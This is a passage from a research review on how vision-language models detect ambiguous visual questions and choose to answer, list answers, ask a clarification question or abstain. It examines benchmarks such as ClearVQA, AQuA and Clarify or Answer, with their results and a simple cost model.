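The questions came from VQA v2 and three other datasets, which test general knowledge, reasoning and reading text in images. The researchers kept questions of at least 13 words for which more than three people had given the same answer, and dropped yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 then blurred each one and wrote a reference clarification question. These examples, slightly reworded, come from its instructions:

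| Kind of ambiguity | Clear question | Blurred question | Reference clarification question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | What material are these umbrellas made of? | What material are they made of? | Are you referring to the colourful umbrellas? |
| Unclear intent | In what popular city can you find this type of bus? | Where can you find this type of bus? | Do you want to know the city? |
| Spelling | Why would we suspect that these bears are male and female? | Why would we suspect that these beers are male and female? | By "beers", do you mean "bears"? |

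GPT-4 worked from a caption instead of the image, so when it replaced "umbrellas" with "they", it could not check whether the image showed anything else that "they" could refer to.

Twelve volunteers screened ClearVQA's test questions. They checked that each blurred question was ambiguous and something a real user might ask, and that the reference clarification question would help. They accepted 82% of the referential questions, 81% of those with unclear intent and 76% of those with spelling mistakes. The dataset has 4,025 test questions and 17,334 training questions.

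### Training a model to ask

The researchers trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and called the results Ask-LLaVA. They began with supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which the model asks a clarification question, receives a "yes" and then answers. In some conversations, the model first guesses wrong and receives a "no". They also mixed in clear questions with direct answers, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask for clarification every time.

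They then used preference optimisation. For a blurred question, the preferred reply was the clarification question and the rejected one was a direct answer. For a clear question, the preferred reply was the correct answer and the rejected one was a needless clarification question, which they produced by making the model start its reply with words such as "Are you referring to".

During testing, GPT-4 plays the user. It answers only "yes" if the model's clarification question means the same as the reference question, and only "no" otherwise. The model has up to three turns. If it still hasn't found the right meaning, the system discards the exchange and the model answers the ambiguous question directly.

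These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter systems:

| System | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, the base model | 31.9% |
| Rewriting with the method of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | 32.1% |
| Rewriting with RepARe | 34.4% |
| Ask-LLaVA after fine-tuning | 36.2% |
| Ask-LLaVA after preference optimisation | 37.9% |

With 4,025 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the 6-point gain over the base model is too large to be due to chance. Scores rose most on questions with spelling mistakes, from 36.3% to 45.7%, while scores on questions with unclear intent rose from 29.4% to 33.9%. A misspelt word usually has one sensible correction that fits the picture, but a vague question can have many possible meanings, and the model has three turns to guess the right one.

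Much stronger models have since replaced LLaVA-1.5, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores themselves.

### What produced the gain

To check whether Ask-LLaVA's extra training on visual questions had improved its answers even without clarification, the researchers told it to answer directly. It scored 31.6%, about the same as the base model, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

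The gain might also come from having any additional text about the image. To test this, the researchers replaced the exchange with a question asking whether the user meant the image described in a caption, and always answered "yes". This raised the score to 33.3%, so extra description might account for 1.7 of the 6.3 points.

That leaves 4.6 points, some of which may not come from the user's reply. A clarification question such as "Are you referring to the colourful umbrellas?" also makes the original question more specific, and RepARe gained 2.5 points over the base model by making questions more specific without consulting anyone. A further test could automatically answer "yes" to Ask-LLaVA's first clarification question, whether or not its guess was right. The difference between that score and 37.9% would be a better estimate of what the user contributes.

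### Does the model ask at the right time?

The researchers mixed the blurred questions with an equal number of clear ones and recorded when each model asked for clarification. Recall is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model asked, and precision is the share of its clarification questions that were about ambiguous questions. Because the two groups were the same size, one can also work out how often a model asked needlessly:

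share of clear questions queried = recall × (1/precision − 1)

| Model | Recall | Precision | Share of clear questions queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.33 | 0.88 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.71 | 19% |
| Ask-LLaVA 13B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 4% |

Ask-LLaVA therefore did not ask for clarification on 46% of the ambiguous questions. If its 6.3-point accuracy gain came entirely from the 54% it asked about, its accuracy on those rose by about 12 points (6.3 / 0.54).

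Precision also depends on how common ambiguous questions are. If only 10% of real users' questions were ambiguous and Ask-LLaVA behaved as it did in the test, its precision would fall from 0.94 to about 0.63. More than a third of its clarification questions would be unnecessary, even though it would still ask for clarification on only 4% of the clear questions.

*AmbiSteer* uses two other measures. The clarification rate is the share of replies that ask a relevant clarification question. A reply such as "The bus is red, but did you mean a different one?" doesn't count, because it commits to one bus before asking. Behavioural accuracy gives credit for asking when a question is ambiguous and for not asking when it is clear.

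The clarification rate can be misleading by itself. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, its clarification rate on ambiguous ClearVQA questions rose from almost nothing to 44%. When they also adjusted its internal activity to encourage asking, the rate reached 92%. But it then asked about most of the clear questions too, and its behavioural accuracy fell from 63.0% with the instruction alone to 51.3%, barely better than the 50% a model would get by always asking.

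A model can have information about an ambiguity and still not ask about it, just as it can fail to list several answers. A simple classifier using Qwen3-VL's hidden states labelled 77% of the ClearVQA questions correctly, compared with 59% for one using only the questions' wording. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds a similar gap with the text-only questions of AmbigQA, where language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

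Models also seldom ask for better visual evidence. *ProactiveBench* (2026) tested 22 models on problems that a user could solve by, for example, moving the camera or removing an obstruction. When models couldn't see enough, they tended to decline to answer or invent something, and explicit hints to ask for help made only a limited difference. Fine-tuning helped, even in situations not covered in training. When a blind person asks whether milk has expired, asking them to turn the carton round may be more useful than asking what they meant.

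### Which clarification questions are useful?

A model can ask for clarification at the right moment but still ask a poor question. Volunteers rated samples of 100 clarification questions on whether they matched the image, reflected something the user might want, and were specific. Ask-LLaVA 13B scored 1.65 and GPT-4o scored 1.30 on a combined score that seems to be out of 2.

GPT-4o's questions matched the images slightly better, but many were vague requests for more context. Ask-LLaVA proposed a specific meaning, as in "Are you asking in which major city the woman is most likely sitting outdoors?"

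The rating instructions class a general request for details as unclear, which favours Ask-LLaVA's style. A specific guess is easy to answer when it is right, but when it is wrong, a user who can say only "no" can't explain what they meant. "Which part of the picture are you asking about?" lets them explain straight away.

The number of possible readings matters a lot when a model proposes them one at a time. The 575 ambiguous questions in *Knowing but Not Showing* average 4.3 readings each. If a question has four equally likely readings and a model proposes one per turn, it will find the right one within three turns 75% of the time. An open question could identify the right reading in one turn if the user understands what information the model needs.

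*Asking What Matters*, a paper on software engineering, identifies two properties of an effective clarification question: it asks for information that affects the task, and the user can provide that information. A model trained on this basis solved as many underspecified software problems as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Both properties also apply to clarification questions about images. For example, "Do you mean the red bottle or the blue one?" could be relevant but impossible for a blind person to answer.

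### Are the blurred questions really ambiguous?

ClearVQA's main advantage is that each question has a known intended meaning, but some of its questions don't need clarification. For *AmbiSteer*, a master's student in computational linguistics relabelled 1,928 of ClearVQA's referential questions. The student labelled 51.6% of them ambiguous, 32.8% clear, 5.9% uncertain and 9.6% poor quality. One question labelled clear was "What is written on his hat?"

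ClearVQA's volunteers judged 96% of the referential questions ambiguous, and part of their disagreement with the student may come from the instructions. The volunteers had to say whether the blurred question was ambiguous compared with the original, and "they" seems vaguer right after reading "umbrellas". The student had to decide whether the picture and wording identified the object. But the student could also see the original question and its answer, which may have made the intended object seem more obvious than it would to someone who hadn't seen them. Because there was only one annotator, the exact share is uncertain.

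If about a third of these questions are clear, Ask-LLaVA's recall is probably higher than 0.54, since some of the questions it missed needed no clarification. Its precision is probably lower than measured, because asking about a clear question was counted as correct. The accuracy gain is still real, but in some cases the exchange may have helped by restating the question more explicitly rather than by settling what the user meant.

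The researchers also tested Ask-LLaVA on 400 ambiguous questions that people had written for VQA v2. Accuracy rose from 35.3% with direct answers to 39.7% with clarification, or about 18 more correct answers. The model asked for clarification in only 41% of cases (a recall of 0.41), so the gain per clarification question was about 11 points, close to the 12 points on ClearVQA. This suggests that the overall gain was smaller than on ClearVQA because the model asked less often.

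These questions are naturally worded, but nobody recorded what their askers meant. Volunteers used the official answers to write the reference clarification questions, so the simulated user's intended meaning is whatever makes the official answer correct. If most people had answered "daisy" to the question about the daisies, the simulated user would be asking about species, even if the person who wrote the question wanted to know the colour.

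The questions that Madinei and colleagues collected would avoid both problems, because the participants asked their own questions and clicked on the object they meant. One photograph showed apples and marshmallows, and two participants asked whether the "food" was healthy. A simulated user given the item each person clicked on could correctly answer "Do you mean the apples or the marshmallows?" Researchers would still need to check which questions are ambiguous, because another participant's question about the same picture was clear.

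### Asking for a fact outside the image

ClearVQA deals with unclear wording, while *Clarify or Answer* is mainly about context-dependent questions, such as the one about the clock. Its dataset, ContextClarify, adapts items from CODIS so that each depends on one missing fact. It has 266 context-dependent questions and 266 contrasting versions that include the fact. Each context-dependent question has a reference clarification question, which GPT-4o drafted and the researchers reviewed.

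The system has a controller that decides whether to ask or answer, a second component that writes the clarification question, and a third that produces the final answer, using the user's reply if there is one. The main version asks at most one question. Allowing more turns usually brought little further improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy.

The researchers trained the controller on examples labelled "answer" or "clarify". They trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, in which it writes several candidate questions q₁ to q_N for the same image and receives a reward R for each. A candidate's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

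Aᵢ = R(qᵢ) − (1/N) Σ R(qⱼ)

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The reward is the sum of five parts:

| Part | What earns credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words | +0.5, otherwise −0.5 |
| Relevance | Has a specific form, such as "A or B", and a keyword for the kind of missing fact, such as "country" or "morning" | +0.3 for both, +0.1 for one, −0.1 for neither |
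| Resolution | The reply changes the final answer | +0.5, otherwise −0.3 |
| Novelty | Shares few words with the original question | +0.3, −0.1 or −0.3 |
| Similarity to the reference | GPT-4o judges how close it is to the reference clarification question | 0 to 1 |

Novelty depends on the number of distinct words that the clarification question shares with the user's question, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A ratio below 0.6 earns 0.3 points, and one above 0.8 loses 0.3. For the clock, "What is the current time on a 24-hour clock?" shares 8 of 13 words with the user's question, or 0.62, so it loses 0.1 points. The question about morning or afternoon shares 4 of 17, or 0.24, and earns 0.3.

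The resolution score can penalize a model for asking the right clarification question. Suppose a model would have answered 10:20 without asking. If it asks and the user says it is morning, the answer stays the same and the question loses 0.3 points. The same question would have earned 0.5 points if the user had said "evening". A fairer score would check whether any plausible reply would change the answer.

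The reward also does not directly measure whether the user could answer the clarification question. Because people reviewed the reference questions, these may indirectly encourage answerable questions.

Still, the training seems to have improved the questions. The researchers rated a 30% sample of the test items from 0 to 1 for how fully each clarification question would resolve the problem. For the largest model, the average rating was 0.50 with prompting alone, 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.88 after reinforcement learning. In a separate test on the smallest model, removing the novelty score caused the largest drop in an automatic measure of the questions' effectiveness, from 0.25 to 0.11.

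### Results on three datasets

The researchers built the system from three open models, with about 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with simple prompting, a version that always asks, and a version whose controller is always right. They report that only the last of these had higher overall accuracy than the full system on ContextClarify.

| Model | Always asks | Perfect controller |
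|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 23.8% ± 3.0 | 36.1% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.1% ± 3.0 | 42.1% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.7% ± 3.0 | 45.2% ± 3.0 |

These 95% confidence intervals come from three runs on the same test questions, so they measure variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the small test set. With about 80 questions, a score of 45% has a sampling margin of about 11 points either way. ContextClarify therefore provides weak evidence about the exact size of any improvement.

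The other two tests used data from outside ContextClarify. *Clarify or Answer* calls one of them "VizWiz", but it cites VQ-FocusAmbiguity. It also describes all of the questions as ambiguous, although *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* reports a nearly even split, so the researchers presumably used only the ambiguous ones. They don't give confidence intervals for these results:

| Dataset | Model | Prompting | Always asks | Full system | Perfect controller |
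|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearVQA | InternVL3 2B | 1.5% | 15.0% | 21.3% | 30.5% |
| ClearVQA | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 7.5% | 17.5% | 25.3% | 35.8% |
| ClearVQA | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.3% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| VQ-FocusAmbiguity | InternVL3 2B | 4.0% | 31.0% | 31.5% | 31.0% |
| VQ-FocusAmbiguity | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 16.5% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| VQ-FocusAmbiguity | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 22.5% | 39.5% | 37.5% | 39.5% |

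Every question in the VQ-FocusAmbiguity test is ambiguous, so a perfect controller would always ask for clarification. The results suggest that asking helps these models, but they can't show whether the system can distinguish questions that need clarification from those that don't.

ClearVQA includes clear questions, so it is a better test of when to ask. The full system beat always asking by 6 to 14 points, and a perfect controller would have added another 7 to 11. However, the trained controllers were right only 47% to 53% of the time here, about the same as random guessing. On ContextClarify, the 7B controller was right 70% of the time, but the two smaller ones were right only 50% and 54% of the time.

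The 7B results on ClearVQA are also hard to reconcile. The controller's precision and recall imply that the full system asked for clarification on roughly 78% of the questions, so it should have scored close to the version that always asks, but it scored 14 points higher. If both results come from the same set-up, then on at least 62% of the questions the full system answered directly, it must have been right where the version that always asks was wrong. That seems unlikely with such a weak controller.

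Human graders found smaller improvements on ClearVQA. The main scores come from GPT-4o as a model judge, but the researchers also graded 20% of the test answers themselves:

| Model | Prompting, human grades | Full system, human grades | Gain, human grades | Gain, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 27.6% | 33.3% | 5.7 points | 19.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 23.3% | 34.1% | 10.8 points | 17.8 points |
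| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26.3% | 37.5% | 11.2 points | 26.2 points |

The judge and the human graders agreed on about 82% of answers, and when they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. On ClearVQA it seems to have been especially strict with the prompted models, which made the improvement look larger. All three models also improved in the human grades, although the human sample is small. On ContextClarify, the human grades for the 7B model rose from 31.6% to 47.4%.

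### What a simulated user can know

The biggest weakness of *Clarify or Answer* is that it uses GPT-4o to simulate the user. GPT-4o receives the image and the clarification question and writes a plausible reply, but it has to make up the missing fact because the image doesn't contain it. For example, when the system asked whether the clock showed morning or afternoon, GPT-4o replied "In the morning."

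In another example, a user wants to buy two bottles of milk and asks whether their hand gesture is appropriate. The system asks where they are, GPT-4o replies "In Greece", and the system says the gesture isn't appropriate. That may be good advice for someone in Greece, but the example doesn't show whether the system would have helped a user in another country.

This makes the accuracy scores difficult to interpret. The researchers say that the judge compares each final answer with a reference answer. If the reference is 22:20 and the simulated user says it is morning, the judge will mark a system wrong for correctly using the reply and answering 10:20. But the judge's published instructions include only the image, the question and the answer. With only those, a judge could accept either time, even from a model that guessed.

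Researchers could avoid this problem by using the paired contexts in CODIS. They could give the simulated user one context, have the system ask its question, then repeat the test with the other context and require both answers to be correct.

The made-up replies matter less for VQ-FocusAmbiguity. If a picture shows three bottles and the model asks which one the user means, GPT-4o can choose any of them, as a real person might. To check the answer, the judge would then need to know which bottle GPT-4o chose.

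ClearVQA's simulated user has a fixed intended meaning, but only in the form of a reference sentence, and it doesn't look at the picture. It could reject a useful clarification question because the wording differs too much from the reference. It also answers only yes or no, so it can't choose between options when asked "Do you mean the umbrellas or the lanterns?" Unlike real people, it never misunderstands a question or loses patience. ClearVQA could therefore underestimate both how much a good exchange would help and how often exchanges with real people would fail.

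The test also does not penalize failed exchanges. When the simulated user says "no" three times, ClearVQA discards the conversation and scores only the direct answer. A person would have spent time answering those questions and might have given up after the second.

### Evidence from people

Both ClearVQA and *Clarify or Answer* had people check data or rate replies, but not take part in the conversations. *Clarify or Answer* describes testing with human participants as an important next step. Such a test would need people who have their own reasons for asking, because someone given a prepared question may not be able to answer the model's clarification question, such as whether a clock shows morning or evening.

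*Say It My Way* (2026) studies how blind users try to control a system's replies, but its design could be adapted to study how they respond to clarification questions. Its 11 blind participants first tried Be My AI, a commercial app that answers questions about photographs, in five prepared situations in a laboratory. They then used it in daily life and each shared at least 25 interactions, along with their goals and reflections, before a final interview.

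Researchers could use the same kind of diary with an application that asks clarification questions. Ideally, participants would write down their goal before the system replied. Researchers could then compare each clarification question with that goal to see whether it concerned something the person cared about, and count how often people could answer and how often they gave up.

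## Choosing whether to answer, list, ask or abstain

A clarification question takes up the user's time, and some users would rather have an imperfect answer immediately. Someone who asks what colour "the bus" is when the picture shows two may prefer hearing both colours to getting a question back. So a model that can ask still has to choose between answering for the most likely reading, listing an answer for each reading, asking the user, and abstaining (declining to answer).

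### When asking makes sense

The argument for asking has four premises:

1. The model can detect that the question is ambiguous.
2. The user can reply cheaply.
3. The reply improves the answer.
4. A wrong guess costs more than a question.

How well models detect ambiguity depends on its source. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Resolving* with 480 Japanese instructions to a robot, each paired with an image from the robot's viewpoint. Two open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma3, recognised the ambiguity in about 97% of instructions made ambiguous by a pronoun, such as "put it on the table". They recognised it in only 33% and 40% of cases where the image showed several objects that fit the instruction, such as "pass me the mug" with several mugs in view. The models seem to react more to vague words than to what the picture shows. Both are fairly small, so larger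 ones may do better.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found something similar with the instruction "place the spiral piece". In the text version of the test, the researchers added five similar pieces to the board without changing the instruction. The models chose the right piece much less often but were hardly more likely to hold back.

How inconvenient a reply is depends on the user and the device. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, point out that long answers are awkward on small screens and in speech, and that some users dislike long conversations.

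The gains on ClearVQA and in *Clarify or Answer* are some of the evidence that replies to clarifying questions improve answers. *AQuA* also tested two small trained models on 100 highly ambiguous questions, with a hint identifying the intended object in each, and they answered 80% and 73% correctly. *AQuA* doesn't report how often the models would have been right by guessing, so the test shows that they can use a hint but not how much it helped.

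A wrong guess may do very little harm if the user can correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting immediately and accepting correction later. When corrections were possible, asking first often had no benefit over acting immediately.

### What a question is worth

Researchers have long treated this choice as a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for interactive systems, which include using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while considering its drawbacks.

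A small model illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs L, and a clarification question costs c. Let p be the probability that the user means the likeliest reading, and q the probability that the model answers correctly once it has the right reading. Assume that an answer to the wrong reading is always wrong, and that the user's reply always reveals the right one. The expected values are:

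guess = pq(1 + L) − L

ask = q(1 + L) − L − c

Subtracting the first from the second shows that asking pays when:

q(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

Take the invented values q = 0.9, L = 1 and c = 0.2. If two readings are equally likely, p is 0.5 and the left side is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, well above c, so the model should ask. If p is 0.95, the left side is only 0.09, and the model should answer without asking. For a question about medicine, L might be 9. The left side is then 0.45 even when p is 0.95, so asking is again better than guessing.

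Listing is an alternative if the user can pick out the relevant answer. If each answer after the first costs b to read or hear, a list of k answers that covers every reading has the value:

list = q(1 + L) − L − (k − 1)b

Listing is better than asking when (k − 1)b is less than c. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, listing is better than asking for two answers, equally good for three, and worse for more than three. If the user has to listen to the answers, b might be 0.3, and asking would be better even for two.

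If abstaining is worth 0, the four responses compare as follows:

| Response | p = 0.5, L = 1 | p = 0.95, L = 1 | p = 0.95, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | −0.10 | 0.71 | −0.45 |
| List two answers | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Ask | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, abstaining is best. Asking a clarification question establishes what the user meant, but it doesn't make the model better at reading a label, and a 10% error rate is too high when errors are this serious.

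The possibility of correction changes the result. Let r be the probability that the user notices a misunderstanding and corrects it, and d the cost of doing so. If the first answer does no harm before the correction, asking pays when:

(1 − p)[q(1 + L)(1 − r) + rd] > c

If users always notice wrong guesses and a correction takes as long as a question, asking is never worthwhile, because every question takes time but a correction is needed only when the guess was wrong. But people often don't correct mistakes. With r = 0.38 (the correction rate in the football study by Lee and colleagues), p = 0.5, L = 1 and d = 0.2, the left side is about 0.6, so asking is still worthwhile.

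Berant and colleagues trained a text-only model to make this kind of choice. Its reward for a conversation was:

reward = accuracy − α × number of clarification questions − β × number of words in the answer

The researchers told the model the values of α and β each time and trained it on the conversations that scored best under those values. It learned to ask when the penalty for questions was low, list answers when the penalty for words was low, and guess when both penalties were high. It also adapted to penalty values not used in training. Models that were only given instructions didn't adjust properly to the penalties, even when they reasoned step by step. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) applies a similar rule to picking out an object in a scene, with a penalty of 0.1 for each question about one of the object's attributes.

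In both studies, the researchers simulated the users and chose the penalties. A real assistant would have to estimate the penalties, which could differ between two questions from the same person. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from users' preferences or feedback but leave this to future work.

### Declining to answer

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* that a model should abstain rather than answer incorrectly. They judged models by coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers, and risk, which is its error rate on those questions. A model that answers only when it is very confident will usually have low coverage and low risk.

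In the cost model above, abstaining is better than guessing when pq is less than L/(1 + L). The VQA model should answer only if it is at least 50% sure of being right when L is 1, and at least 90% sure when L is 9. In practice, abstaining isn't always worth 0, because a person who gets no answer may have to wait for a neighbour to read the label.

A simple way to abstain is to decline whenever the probability of the model's top answer falls below a threshold, but this doesn't distinguish an ambiguous question from one the model can't answer. Suppose again that a model gives "daisy" a probability of 0.6 and "purple" 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, it would decline to answer even though it has identified both the species and the colour. Listing both answers would be more useful.

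Most later tests of abstention use questions that the image can't answer. *Dr. No* (2026), which adjusts models' internal activity to make them abstain, describes two of these tests. UNK-VQA makes questions unanswerable, for example by changing a noun or an attribute so that they no longer fit the picture. MM-UPD pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version. Its dual accuracy metric gives a model credit only if it answers the first and abstains on the second, so a model can't score well by always answering or always declining.

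An option marked "Unanswerable" hints that the model may decline to answer, but real users' questions rarely include one. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) therefore tests whether models abstain without such a hint.

Vision-language models seldom abstain without special instructions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three models on 2,079 items and found that even simple confidence thresholds worked better than the models' own decisions about when to abstain. The models did abstain when the image or text was missing, but when the evidence was blurred or contradictory, they tried to interpret it and answered.

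Some benchmarks also count abstention as the right response to ambiguity. In *MMOOC* (2026), the reference answer to "What is the object next to it?" is "I can't answer" if "it" could be one of several objects. That is better than a confident guess, but it leaves the user to work out what was wrong with the question, which asking "Next to which object?" would make clear.

### Four levels of ambiguity

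*AQuA*, which Jang and Kim presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, trains models to choose among several responses. It sorts questions about MS COCO photographs into four levels:

| Level | Objects that stand out | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number, since the question names its target | What food is on the baking tray? | Answer directly |
| 1 | One | What toppings are on this? | Say what "this" refers to, then answer |
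| 2 | Two or three | What is on this plate? | Answer for each |
| 3 | Five or more | What shape is this furniture? | Ask which one |

For levels 1 to 3, the level depends on how many objects in the photograph have a saliency score above 0.6. The score combines an object's size and position:

saliency = 0.7 × area ratio + 0.3 × closeness to the centre

The published description refers to "normalized distance" from the centre, but it presumably means closeness, since otherwise objects at the edge would score higher.

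The area ratio is also unclear. If it meant the share of the photograph that an object's box covers, even an object in the exact centre would need to cover more than 43% of the picture to score above 0.6. Five boxes that size could fit only by overlapping heavily. The ratio may instead compare each object with the largest one, but the description doesn't include a definition, which anyone applying the rule to other photographs would need.

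GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers, and the smaller GPT-5-mini filtered them. The dataset has 3,600 training items and 3,600 test items, divided equally among the levels. Two crowd workers checked each test item, and Jang and Kim kept only those that both workers approved.

They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and InternVL3 2B, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on just 60 examples. GPT-5-mini gave each reply a reward:

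- 1 if it used the intended strategy and had no factual errors
- 0.7 if it used the intended strategy but had a factual error
- 0 if it used any other strategy

Under this rule, a list that gets one bus's colour wrong scores 0.7, while a correct answer about a single bus scores 0 if the intended response was a list.

The main measure is strategic accuracy, the share of replies that GPT-5-mini assigns to the intended level. These are some of the results:

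| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5, told the four strategies | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the four strategies | 99.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 30.1% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, before training | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
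| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, after training | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| InternVL3 2B, after training | 98.8% | 80.0% | 59.7% | 78.0% | 79.1% |

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before training, Qwen's 33.3% at level 2 came largely from its tendency to express uncertainty and offer several possibilities, whatever the level of the question.

The trained models also did well on photographs from another collection, Open Images. Qwen scored between 76% and 97% at each level. The researchers generated these questions in the same way as the training questions, so the result shows that the training carries over to new photographs, but not whether it carries over to questions that people ask in their own words.

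GPT-5's replies were still consistent with the image much more often than the trained Qwen model's (98.4% versus 81.1%). Qwen made about as many errors before training as after it, even though lists contain more claims that could be wrong.

### What strategic accuracy rewards

Levels 0 and 1 both call for a direct answer, but the judge grades them differently. It is instructed to ignore the question and classify the reply by its form. At level 1, the reply must explain what the ambiguous word refers to and then answer. "It's topped with mustard and ketchup" would therefore probably count as a level 0 reply and score zero, even if the model had correctly taken "this" to mean the hot dog.

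GPT-5's 0.7% at level 1 therefore doesn't show that it misunderstood 99.3% of those questions. If any direct answer counted at levels 0 and 1, a model that always answered directly would score 50% overall instead of 25%. The trained models would still be far ahead because of levels 2 and 3, but the gap would be much smaller.

One reason to reward the longer form is that a user who hears "The hot dog has mustard and ketchup on it" can tell which item the model chose. But that benefit comes from clear wording, which a separate score could measure.

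Jang and Kim themselves combined levels 0 and 1 when they asked people to choose a strategy. Three crowd workers looked at each of 200 questions, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the intended one:

| Level | Items on which people chose the intended strategy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| 1 | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| 2 | 32 of 50 | 64% |
| 3 | 32 of 50 | 64% |

Jang and Kim describe human agreement at levels 2 and 3 as high overall, but the trained Qwen model matched the intended strategy more often, 82% of the time at level 2 and 86% at level 3. With 50 items, the human figures have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the differences are probably real. The model follows the dataset's rule for when to list and when to ask more closely than people do.

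That doesn't make the model's choices better or worse than people's. The workers disagreed mainly about whether one object stood out and whether to ask a question when there were three or four possibilities or list them all. In the cost model, listing three answers was exactly as good as asking a question when b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, so a small difference in patience would be enough to change a person's choice.

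The boundary between levels 2 and 3 also moved when the researchers increased the number of reinforcement learning examples from 60 to 120. Qwen's score rose from 86% to 92% at level 3 and fell from 82% to 73% at level 2. A better test would accept either response in borderline cases, or tell the model how much the user minds long answers and extra questions.

The wording of the questions also partly reveals their level, so a model could learn much of the task by detecting the word "this". Level 0 questions can't contain words such as "this" or "it", and questions at the other levels must. *AmbiSteer* found that a simple classifier without access to the pictures could separate level 2 from levels 0 and 1 with 83.7% accuracy.

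### Steering only when the question is ambiguous

*AmbiSteer*, from November 2026, changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same question. One reply in each pair asked for clarification or listed several answers, and the other committed to one object. They presented the two as options A and B, recorded the model's hidden state when it chose each, and averaged the differences:

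v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the hidden state for the reply that acknowledges the ambiguity in pair i, hᵢ⁻ is the one for the reply that doesn't, and N is the number of pairs. While the model writes a new reply, the researchers change its hidden state h to:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α encourages asking or listing, and a negative α discourages it. They did this in five neighbouring layers of the network.

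The steering tests used three open models of about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2. The goal was for the models to ask a clarifying question on ClearVQA and to list the possible answers on level 2 of AQuA. Steering had little reliable effect unless the prompt also told the model to ask or list if the question was ambiguous.

To keep models from asking or listing when a question is clear, the full system adds a classifier based on Qwen3-VL's hidden state. If it predicts that the question is ambiguous, α is positive, and otherwise it is negative. Averaged over the models and datasets, the results were:

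| Method | Asks or lists on ambiguous questions | Asks or lists on clear questions | Behavioural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and steering | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| Prompt, steering and classifier | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

Behavioural accuracy averaged about 62% with the prompt alone, and steering without the classifier lowered it slightly. Steering with a perfect classifier would have raised it to about 88%. On ClearVQA, most of the remaining errors came from the classifier, which was right 77% of the time. On AQuA, the classifier was right 94% of the time, and the models more often failed to produce the intended behaviour when steered.

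Half of the test questions were ambiguous, probably a far higher proportion than among most users' questions. If only 10% were ambiguous, the full system would behave correctly about 82% of the time, and a model that always answered directly would be correct 90% of the time. But behavioural accuracy counts a needless question and a missed ambiguity as equally bad.

The cost model gives a fairer comparison. With p = 0.5, L = 1 and c = 0.2, failing to ask about an ambiguous question loses 0.7, and asking about a clear one loses 0.2. If every ask-or-list reply cost as much as a question, the expected losses per 100 questions would be:

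| Method | Missed ambiguities | Needless questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Prompt and steering | 1.0 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Prompt, steering and classifier | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

So the classifier could make steering worthwhile even when ambiguous questions are uncommon, at least with these invented penalties. Without the classifier, users would be better off with a model that never asked.

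The system doesn't choose between asking and listing, because the prompt for each dataset specifies which to do. To choose among answering, listing, asking and abstaining, it would need further signals, such as the number of possible referents and whether the user can see the screen.

It also doesn't ensure that the listed answers are true. A student checked 100 replies per model on AQuA, half of them to ambiguous questions. Of each model's 50 checked replies to ambiguous questions, 26 to 31 listed several answers without a factual error, and another 9 to 16 listed several answers with at least one. Across the three models, 71% of the replies to ambiguous questions were consistent with the picture, compared with 83% of the replies to clear ones.

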